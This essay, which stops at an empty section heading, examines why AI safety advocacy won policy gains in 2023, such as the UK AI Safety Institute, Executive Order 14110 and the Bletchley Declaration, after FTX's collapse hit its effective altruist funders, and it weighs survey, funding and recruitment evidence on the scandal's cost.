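# Why AI safety made its policy gains of 2023 after the collapse of FTX

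## Effective altruism, AI safety and the fall of FTX

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Until 2023 it was a small field with little influence on government. Much of its money and many of its people came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

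The twelve months after FTX collapsed were the most successful for AI safety in politics up to then. Leading scientists signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and the US president signed an executive order on AI. The British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models.

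### The movement and the field

Effective altruism formed around a group of Oxford philosophers, including Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its early message was about charity and careers. Its followers gave most of their money to global health and development (malaria nets, for example) and to animal welfare, according to a summary by The Economist in The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*. The movement also promoted "earning to give", advising able graduates to take highly paid jobs and donate much of their salary, reasoning that the money would do more good than their own work at a charity.

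Longtermism, a later addition to effective altruism, holds that the lives of future people matter as much as the lives of people alive now, and that this should shape what we do today. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than almost any ordinary charity. Jeremy Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, lists the dangers that moved up the movement's agenda as a result: pandemics, bioweapons, nuclear war, asteroids, and powerful AI whose aims conflict with ours. Climate change ranked lower because effective altruists thought it unlikely to kill everyone.

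Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism, because someone who expects dangerous systems within a couple of decades has enough reason to worry for people already alive. So AI safety could in principle exist without effective altruism, even while it depended largely on the movement's money.

AI safety was obscure enough in 2022 that Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, explained the term to business readers. Kahn wrote that insiders usually used it to mean preventing a superpowerful future system from destroying humanity. A rival camp, "AI ethics", dealt with racist or sexist software and wrongful arrests, and relations between the two were bitter. It was respectable at the time to doubt, as Kahn did, that AI capable of endangering civilization was imminent.

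The overlap between effective altruism and AI safety is hard to quantify. Kahn reports that "a fair number" of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit, either believed in effective altruism or at least shared its view of AI as one of the most consequential technologies ever. The second group includes people who had no ties to the movement. Donors divided similarly. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind the foundation Open Philanthropy, was an adherent. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, held many of the same beliefs about AI without necessarily belonging to the movement.

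### What Bankman-Fried paid for

Bankman-Fried came to the movement through MacAskill. On Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024), MacAskill recalled that the two met over lunch in the Boston area in 2012, before one of MacAskill's talks on careers. Bankman-Fried then took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave away part of his salary, mostly to animal welfare and to groups promoting effective altruism. He later founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and then FTX in 2019.

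By 2022 Bankman-Fried looked likely to become effective altruism's largest funder. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, puts his fortune at more than $22 billion at one point, against an estimated $6.8 billion for Moskovitz. He gave money away through the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million. Nick Beckstead, a longtime colleague of MacAskill's, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. Some of the largest grants went to the movement's own institutions, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill also influenced the fund's name. Bankman-Fried wanted everything to carry the FTX brand, but MacAskill argued that tying a foundation to a company, especially a crypto company, was a bad move.

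In December 2022, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, cited a New York Times count that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. But $500 million of that was an investment in one company, Anthropic, a laboratory that builds advanced models and studies how to make them safe. The investment made up most of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried, and it bought FTX a stake in the company.

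The charitable part was far smaller. The Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety, less than a fifth of what it had awarded by September. Of this, $1.25 million went to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and $1.5 million to Cornell University. The Center for AI Safety, which later organised the extinction statement, received $6.5 million from FTX. *Hard Numbers*, by Nover, lists this sum among the payments the bankrupt company tried to recover. The field stood to lose mainly future money. The fund had talked of giving as much as $1 billion a year, and Kahn expected much of it to go to AI safety.

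According to JURIST's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison*, Bankman-Fried also gave more than $40 million to political groups, most of them Democratic or liberal, in the 18 months before the November 2022 midterm elections, and only George Soros gave the Democratic Party more. He had talked of spending up to $1 billion on the 2024 election. The U.S. Attorney's Office's summary of the case, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, describes millions of dollars in contributions to candidates of both parties and says he took the money from FTX's customers.

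New York Times reporting, republished by the NZ Herald, describes a network of political committees, nonprofits and consultants around FTX. The network's main goal was to make Bankman-Fried the authoritative voice of crypto in Washington, while shaping regulation for the industry "and other causes". Pandemic prevention was the most visible of those other causes. When the exchange fell, some lawmakers rushed to shed his contributions. They had an obvious reason to avoid crypto money, but much less reason to connect it with AI.

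### The collapse, November 2022 to November 2023

An exchange is supposed to hold what its customers deposit, so unlike a bank, which lends deposits out, it should be able to survive a rush of withdrawals. FTX failed because Bankman-Fried had channelled billions of dollars of its customers' deposits to Alameda. On his instructions, colleagues had altered FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit.

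The run on FTX started after CoinDesk, a trade publication, reported on 2 November 2022 that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued (*The Epic Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Exchange*, CoinDesk, 2022). FTT was hard to turn into cash, which raised doubts about both firms. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell all its FTT, worth about $580 million. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX stopped paying them. On 8 November FTX agreed to sell itself to Binance, according to 6abc's *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*, but Binance pulled out the next day after looking at the books. Blockworks' *FTX Bankrupt, Hacked, Investigated* records that two US regulators also opened inquiries into FTX's handling of customer funds on 9 November. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy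 along with more than 130 affiliated companies, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive.

The Future Fund's team had already resigned. Five signatories, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, wrote in an open letter that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for their grants. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Kahn dates the resignation to the Friday, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), published early that morning, dates it to Thursday 10 November, which must be right.

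Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December, and a New York court unsealed an indictment on eight charges the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Bankman-Fried*. Three of his senior colleagues pleaded guilty. His trial opened on 3 October 2023, according to CourtDaemon's *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*, and for a month former friends testified against him. On 2 November the jury found him guilty on all seven counts he was tried on, which covered fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, according to the *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Conviction Of Samuel Bankman-Fried*.

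The Justice Department decided against a second trial that would have included campaign finance charges, Fortune (2024) reported, so no jury considered Bankman-Fried's political giving as a separate crime. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

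The verdict in the FTX trial came on the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The US executive order had come out three days earlier, while the trial was still running. Two of AI safety's largest gains therefore came in a week when FTX was back at the top of the news, which makes it hard to attribute the field's recovery to people forgetting the scandal.

MacAskill, the person best placed to answer for the movement, said almost nothing in public about FTX during those months. Effective Ventures, a charity whose board he sat on, had hired a law firm to investigate its ties to the exchange and wanted those closely involved to stay silent until the firm finished. He did not give his account until April 2024.

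### What observers expected

Kahn made the most direct forecast about the field on 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy filing. He wrote that if effective altruism fell into disrepute or collapsed, AI safety research "may well suffer with it", because there would be less money and disillusion with the movement would put talented students off the subject. A few weeks later, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported that some grant recipients feared the bankruptcy court would claw back money they had already received, and that many of the organisations faced "an uncertain future".

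Other commentators criticized the movement and its philosophy. The Week judged that the collapse had discredited both effective altruism and longtermism, and collected opinions from the American press. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times asked what the affair showed about effective altruism in principle and in practice, and answered "nothing good". Derek Thompson of The Atlantic thought the effective altruists around Bankman-Fried had built a powerful system whose central figure did not seem to care what they wanted. Eric Levitz, in New York magazine, described a movement in crisis, with some of its institutions suddenly out of money.

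Effective altruism's own leaders largely agreed with its critics. Moskovitz wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient rationalization for it, and that "Either is bad". MacAskill insisted that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, but said he was ashamed if goodwill towards his ideas had helped to launder that fraud. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors and serious damage to its reputation as separate risks in its filings with the British charity regulator. Both happened within about a week, and it hired a crisis communications firm.

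Most of these forecasts concerned research money, recruitment and the reputation of effective altruism. Few people outside the movement were thinking about AI safety's influence on governments, probably because the field had so little influence to lose. People inside the movement did think about it, and by early 2023 some of them expected that a known connection to effective altruism would harm the careers of people working in policy. Their fear was reasonable, because the field's largest prospective donor was facing prison, the movement that had supported the field was in disgrace, and people in Washington had just become wary of anything Bankman-Fried had funded.

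AI safety had its best year in policy in 2023, after the collapse of FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. The scandal and the public's sudden interest in AI therefore began in the same month, which makes it hard to tell whether, or how much, the scandal harmed AI safety. Why did the policy gains come after the scandal and not before it, and did the scandal harm the field at the time?

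## What AI safety gained in 2023, measured against what existed before

A policy gain for AI safety is a change in a government's agenda, institutions or rules that AI safety advocates had wanted and that did not exist before. These gains vary widely in how far they commit a government. The weakest is attention on the agenda, such as when a minister mentions a risk in a strategy or signs a declaration about it, because the minister can easily drop the matter later. A new institution is a stronger commitment because it has staff, a budget and a job to do even when ministers are busy with something else. A binding duty is the strongest because companies must comply with it. A stronger commitment is not always more useful, since a well-funded institute with no legal powers could easily do more for safety than a weak law.

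Checking whether a measure was new is fairly easy, but establishing who wanted it is much harder. Governments rarely record who proposed a clause, and many clauses had several groups of supporters. For example, security officials who have never worried about losing control of AI still want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The content of a measure therefore shows whose concerns it met, but not who got it adopted.

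### What governments had already done

Britain had acknowledged long-term AI risk more than a year before FTX collapsed. In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-level abilities whose aims conflict with ours. It gave the Office for AI, a policy unit, the job of coordinating departments' assessments of long-term risks, and promised to monitor AI progress more closely. It also planned to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

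These were the last two of ten actions on governance in a strategy that aimed above all to make Britain an AI superpower, though anyone working on AI safety in 2021 would have recognised their own concerns in them. Since 2018 the government had held that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector, and that a general AI law would be inappropriate. It promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. The white paper came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and its five principles had no statutory force at first (Seger 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*). British policy still relied on existing regulators applying general principles.

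The United States had done more, though mostly for other reasons. The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, five weeks before FTX's bankruptcy. The first of its five principles, protection from unsafe or ineffective systems, called for rigorous testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, according to the National Law Review's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint*. This sounds very close to what AI safety advocates wanted a year later, but officials had different systems in mind. They offered the Blueprint to workers, patients, doctors, and parents with questions about school software. The reactions collected in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* were mostly favourable, and came from the American Civil Liberties Union's racial justice programme, the Leadership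 Conference on Civil and Human Rights and privacy groups. The White House's *About this Document* page described the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that did not constitute government policy.

Meanwhile the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, was writing a general guide to managing AI risks, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. *Trustworthy AI*, Elham Tabassi's 2022 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes a concept paper from December 2021, drafts from March and August 2022, and a final version due in January 2023. NIST listed safety among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with fairness, privacy and explainability. NIST has no regulatory powers, so companies could choose whether to use the guide.

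NIST published the finished framework on 26 January 2023, after comments from more than 240 contributors, according to IAPP's *US NIST publishes AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. The framework is part of the baseline rather than a gain of 2023, because Congress had commissioned it and NIST had drafted it twice before FTX collapsed.

Neither government at that point had a body able to test the most capable models, and neither required developers to disclose anything about them.

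### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The stated aim, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was to help the country "build and adopt" safe foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. Most observers read it as industrial policy. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described a body for boosting the country's sovereignty and competitiveness. Even on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, thought the main motive appeared to be faster economic growth.

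The taskforce plan gave some attention to safety from the start. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* quotes a statement that the most important capability to develop was the safety and reliability of AI systems, because businesses and the public would then adopt the technology with confidence. On this evidence, the April announcement was at most a partial gain for AI safety.

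The taskforce's purpose then shifted toward AI safety. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of building British leadership in AI safety, and Hogarth spoke of preparing for the first global summit on the subject. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. On 2 November it became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. AI safety's gain in Britain was this change of purpose between April and November. The scientists' extinction statement and Sunak's decision to host the summit came in the same period.

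The new institute was set up to test frontier models before and after their release. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control of AI completely. These included the concerns of both the AI safety camp and the rival AI ethics camp. Ministers also gave the institute priority access to a new supercomputer.

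They did not give it power over the companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces its access to a promise that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made to Sunak in spring 2023 to provide "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had settled what the phrase meant. Officials asked for the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. The officials found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted it had been a mistake. The companies made one concession, agreeing to keep no logs of the government's tests.

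By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. It often kept the results to itself, and it did not reveal whether companies had acted on them. It was a new and unusually well-funded institution, but its work depended on the goodwill of the firms it examined.

### The American companies' promises

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises on safety, security and trust to the Biden administration, which announced them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outside testers "red-team" their models, or attack them to find flaws. The tests would cover misuse, harm to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces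 Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about risks.

Testing for dangerous abilities and protecting against cyberattacks and insider threats suited both AI safety advocates and security officials. Other White House safeguards came from consumer and civil-rights politics. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists making AI-manipulated media easy to identify, protecting privacy and children, and keeping models from promoting discrimination.

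The promises applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, and Amazon described its own undertaking in much the same way. They therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day of the announcement. An Associated Press story, carried by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

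### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI urgent for his administration. It was the only gain that year to impose a binding duty on AI developers.

Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, regular reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception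 or obfuscation. The last of these had seemed an eccentric worry to many people in 2022.

Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on testing. Until then, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and whether a model could copy or spread itself.

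The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, which nobody can measure before a model exists. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The cluster rule therefore let the government know who could train a model above the 10^26 threshold, even if nobody had yet done so.

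The reporting rules required companies to inform the government, but did not allow Commerce to stop a training run or block a release. Before NIST's guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run, but the rules did not require them to run any. Advocates who wanted licences for advanced models, or a pause in training them, got neither.

The reporting rules are in section 4 of the order, on safety and security, which takes up roughly a quarter of the text. Even in that section, several measures came mainly from the security agenda. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models, under emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. Other provisions covered AI in critical infrastructure and the labelling of synthetic images and text. To get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen purchases, the government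 also planned to make federal research money conditional on buying from firms that did so. Effective altruists worried about engineered pandemics too, so their agenda overlapped with the security agenda.

Most of the rest of Biden's order served other groups. Safety and security are one of its eight guiding principles. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Biden promised workers a say, including through collective bargaining, and warned against undue surveillance at work. On civil rights, he cited the Blueprint of 2022 as a foundation. He also ordered easier visas for AI experts, a trial of shared computing resources for researchers, guidance on patents, and two technology competitions to improve veterans' health care. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order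 as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

Most of the order's text had little to do with AI safety, but its main new requirement for developers closely matched the concerns of AI safety advocates. Whether advocates got that requirement included or merely welcomed it depends on who did the drafting, and people at RAND, a large think tank, reportedly took part.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the American institute

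The Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November with a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories included the United States, China, India and Britain, as well as countries that rarely feature in arguments about AI, such as Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that they agreed that AI poses both short-term and longer-term risks, that the makers of powerful systems are responsible for their safety, and that countries should work together to identify and reduce the dangers. They did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

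The mix of short-term and long-term risks was partly a response to critics. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, told Perrigo that early plans had focused almost entirely on distant harms. Kak welcomed the late addition of nearer ones, but still thought that industry had captured the whole conversation. At the summit's gate, protesters from Pause AI wanted a temporary halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest model available to the public, but no government offered one. The British hosts also wanted to reassure the industry. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology minister, told executives that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities.

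Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, describes the disagreement there in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants saw a danger to the species, others saw mostly benefits, and others, including Martin, saw a set of separate, manageable security problems. Martin thought leaders would eventually have to decide whether extinction risk should be the central focus of policy, and that they had not done so at Bletchley. AI safety had won a place on the agenda but had not displaced other participants' priorities.

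Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, lists the practical results that came with the declaration: an agreement on testing models, an international advisory panel, a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and further summits in other countries. Gill thought the package was limited but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. The testing agreement was weaker than it sounded. Martin describes it as a deal between some Western governments and American companies, so it had far fewer members than the declaration. Perrigo noted that Sunak had already announced early access to models in June, and did not explain what was new.

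Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute in London on the day the summit opened. Its tasks were to write guidelines for evaluating the risks of AI systems and to advise regulators on subjects such as watermarks and algorithmic discrimination, so its work included civil rights from the beginning. TIME later reported that its budget was about a tenth of the British institute's and that its offices in Maryland and Colorado were mouldy. It did not get early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024. Both institutes count as new, but the American one was not much more than a plan in 2023.

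### Promises, revocable orders and summits

Several of these measures only loosely fit the definition of a policy gain. The companies' promises of July 2023 changed no government rule, so a strict reader could exclude them. They still count as attention on the agenda, because the White House had taken up the testing of frontier models and spent political effort on it. They matter mainly because they seem to have helped prepare a firmer measure. In July the companies promised to test their models for biological and cyber dangers, and in October Biden required them to report the results.

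Of these measures, the executive order had the most legal force but was among the least durable. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. If Commerce used the full 90 days to set up the reporting duty, the duty existed for barely a year. The order still seems to count as a real gain, because companies had to obey it while it was in force, and Congress can repeal a statute too, though less easily. Durability is better treated as a separate question from legal force, since the British institute could not compel anyone but was still testing models in the week the order was revoked.

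The Bletchley summit set no rules. Martin argues that it was "more a conference than a summit" but that it mattered because it created deadlines. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next meetings, and officials who must report to a meeting in six months have a reason to keep working. Bletchley therefore ranks somewhat above a bare statement of concern, but still in the lowest grade.

### How large the gain was

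AI safety already had some attention from policymakers before FTX collapsed, so it is an exaggeration to say that this gain came only afterwards. In 2021, British ministers had accepted that misaligned AI was a serious long-term risk and had assigned officials to assess it. In the United States, Congress had ordered work on AI risk and the Blueprint had endorsed testing before deployment, although neither was mainly about extinction or loss of control. The main change in 2023 was the seniority of the people paying attention. Long-term risk had previously appeared at the end of a strategy document, and in 2023 it was discussed at a meeting attended by a prime minister and an American vice president.

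The claim is accurate for institutions and binding duties. No government had a team that could test frontier models before 2023, and Britain had a good one by the end of that year. Biden's order was the first to require American developers to tell the government about large training runs. These were large changes for a field that had previously had so little influence.

The gains were modest compared with what many advocates thought the danger required. The binding duty covered only information, applied in one country, and lasted about a year. Britain imposed no duty. A House of Commons committee had asked in August 2023 for a tightly focused AI bill, but Seger records that the King's Speech, in which the government sets out its plans for legislation, made only a minor reference to AI. Much of what governments adopted also appealed to people with no interest in extinction risk, especially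 in national security, so AI safety cannot take full credit for it. A measure with several groups of supporters could have survived the FTX scandal even if one of those groups had lost influence.

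## What a political cost would have looked like, and the evidence for one in 2023

If the FTX scandal weakened AI safety in government, two things must have happened. First, some audience came to think worse of effective altruism or of AI safety, which is reputational damage. Then that worse opinion reduced the field's influence, which is a political cost. For example, a minister might have turned down a meeting, an ally might have walked away, or an official might have dropped a proposal because of who was behind it.

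Reputational damage often has no political cost, because the people whose opinion changes may have no say over the policy. But a scandal that few people notice can do real harm if one of them chairs the committee responsible for the policy.

The right comparison for measuring a cost is what AI safety would have won in 2023 without the scandal. The gains of that year therefore cannot prove that the scandal cost nothing, since the field might otherwise have won more. But a large cost should have left some trace along at least one of these routes:

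- Voters turn against the movement and politicians follow them, which opinion polls would pick up.
- Officials avoid anyone connected to FTX, whatever voters think. Guest lists change and politicians return money.
- Opponents use the scandal as ammunition in articles, hearings and lobbying.
- Money runs out, so organisations close or stop hiring.
- Staff leave, recruits stay away, and those who remain become less willing to speak up.

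### Public opinion

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, and almost none of those who knew of it associated it with FTX. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed the American public before and after the collapse, and in February and March 2023 it also surveyed better-educated and better-informed Americans. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism presented the results that June in a forum post, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* About 99% of respondents who had heard of effective altruism did not mention FTX. Attitudes among this group were still positive and may have improved.

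People who knew about both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement much lower than the comparison group did, by 1.5 standard deviations (d = −1.5). If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who knew about both would rate the movement lower than about 93% of the comparison group did. West attached "large uncertainty" to the figure, presumably because so few people knew about both. Those few may also have already differed from everyone else, for example by following technology news more closely. Still, this is the best evidence in the polling that the scandal damaged the movement's reputation among people who understood the connection.

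Most of the university students in a separate survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the organisers of its university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

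These questions probably missed some of the damage. As a commenter on West's post pointed out, asking people what effective altruism means does not reveal whether they now think less of it. Someone who learned about the movement from a friend in 2019 and was disgusted by it in November 2022 could answer truthfully without mentioning FTX. The commenter would have preferred to ask people directly whether they had any concerns about the movement. The 99% figure therefore shows how rarely people thought of FTX first, and more people could have held it against the movement.

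Google searches support both readings. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), an anonymous analysis posted that October, found that searches for "effective altruism" jumped when FTX went bankrupt and had returned to their early 2022 level by March 2023. But the related searches had become more negative. In the first three months of 2022, only one of the 19 most common was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight were about FTX. The movement therefore still drew few searches, but more of the people searching had heard something bad about it.

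For public opinion to hurt AI safety, voters would have had to know about effective altruism, connect it with FTX, and then connect it with AI policy. The polls suggest that nearly everyone either did not know about effective altruism or did not connect it with FTX. Politicians are therefore unlikely to have felt pressure from voters over AI safety's connection to FTX.

### Morale and recruitment

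The damage was much greater inside the movement. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 effective altruists about the crisis, most of whom had also taken that year's general survey of the community. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than respondents remembered it being at the start of November, with the median falling from 8 to 7. People may misremember how satisfied they were, but daily satisfaction ratings in the general survey, which had opened before the collapse, also fell afterwards.

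People disagreed about whether half a point was a large drop. Rethink Priorities called it small. A commenter on West's post replied that scores on this type of scale almost always fall between 7 and 9.5, because unhappy people leave and don't fill in surveys, so half a point is a large part of the usable range. According to another calculation in the same discussion, among the 951 people who gave ratings for both dates, satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53%, and rose for 4%. Most of those who were less satisfied had dropped by a single point.

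Trust in leaders suffered more, with 31% of respondents saying they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. While 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, only 25% had concerns about its principles. Most respondents therefore blamed the institutions and still accepted the ideas, presumably including the one that AI is dangerous.

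In the survey, people who prioritised long-term causes, including AI, were less concerned about the crisis than people who prioritised causes such as global poverty. They also trusted the central organisations more and were less inclined to hide their connection to the movement. This is a little surprising, since Bankman-Fried's money had gone largely to long-term causes. It suggests that morale held up better among the people most likely to work on AI safety than in the rest of the movement.

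The most politically important figure is that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. This is clear damage to the movement's reputation, but it could help or hurt the movement's influence on AI policy. A policy adviser who stops mentioning effective altruism can still argue for testing AI models, and may be more persuasive as a result. However, a movement that embarrasses its members will find it harder to recruit new advisers.

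Recruitment did weaken in 2023. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost 153 a month after it, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* New pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to promise part of their income to charity, fell by about 70%. The head of Giving What We Can replied that the comparison exaggerated the effect, since pledges always rise and fall with the season and with publicity, and donors in technology and finance had been losing money since early 2022. The board overseeing the organisation had also ordered it to pause its end-of-year campaigns. But the head of Giving What We Can accepted that the scandal had done more harm than most of the community recognised, mainly by making committed supporters, including well-known ones, less willing to speak up for the cause.

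The best evidence on careers in AI safety comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their work and had long steered some towards AI. An employee reported that applications for its advice, website visits and new newsletter subscriptions all fell in the first half of 2023, and thought FTX was plausibly one important reason. All three recovered in the third quarter. The employee added that 80,000 Hours had spent very little on marketing in late 2022, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Kahn had warned that the scandal could put talented students off the field, and it seems to have done so for about six months.

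Even a lasting fall in recruitment would have had little effect on the policies of 2023. A student who turned away from AI safety in the winter after FTX collapsed was still years from advising a minister, so any effect on policy would come later.

### Money

The field mainly lost grants it had expected in later years, since the Future Fund had set aside only about $30 million for AI safety. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, $6 million of the fund's money was for projects on the safety of large language models, including their production of misinformation. Kahn mentions prizes at major machine learning conferences for spotting dangerous behaviour in neural networks.

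No single donor replaced the fund. Fundraisers for organisations in the movement told West that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding effective altruism itself, a few others were deliberately giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. One organisation said that interest in donating to it had grown. West's best guess was that fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered, apart from the loss of FTX, while fundraising for building the movement had suffered mildly to moderately. These reports are anecdotal and come from people whose jobs depend on donor confidence, but they fit the survey, in which members doubted the institutions more than the ideas.

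Small donors were less steady. The number of people giving through EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, was about 10% lower at the start of 2023 than a year earlier and about 20% lower by September. The fund for long-term causes raised $1.3 million between January and August 2023 and another $875,000 in September, so even a severe fall in small donations would have mattered much less than the loss of FTX's Future Fund.

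Larger sums were arriving from elsewhere. By late October 2023, as Nover reports, Amazon had pledged $4 billion to Anthropic and Google had agreed to invest $2 billion, far more than FTX had put into the company. The British government had put £100 million into its taskforce, roughly four times what the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety. This money didn't help small nonprofits that had lost their grants. But there was now a government budget for testing advanced models, which almost no one except philanthropists had wanted to pay for.

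FTX's money may even have contributed to the gains of 2023, since some of it had gone to the group that organised the extinction statement.

### Critics of AI safety

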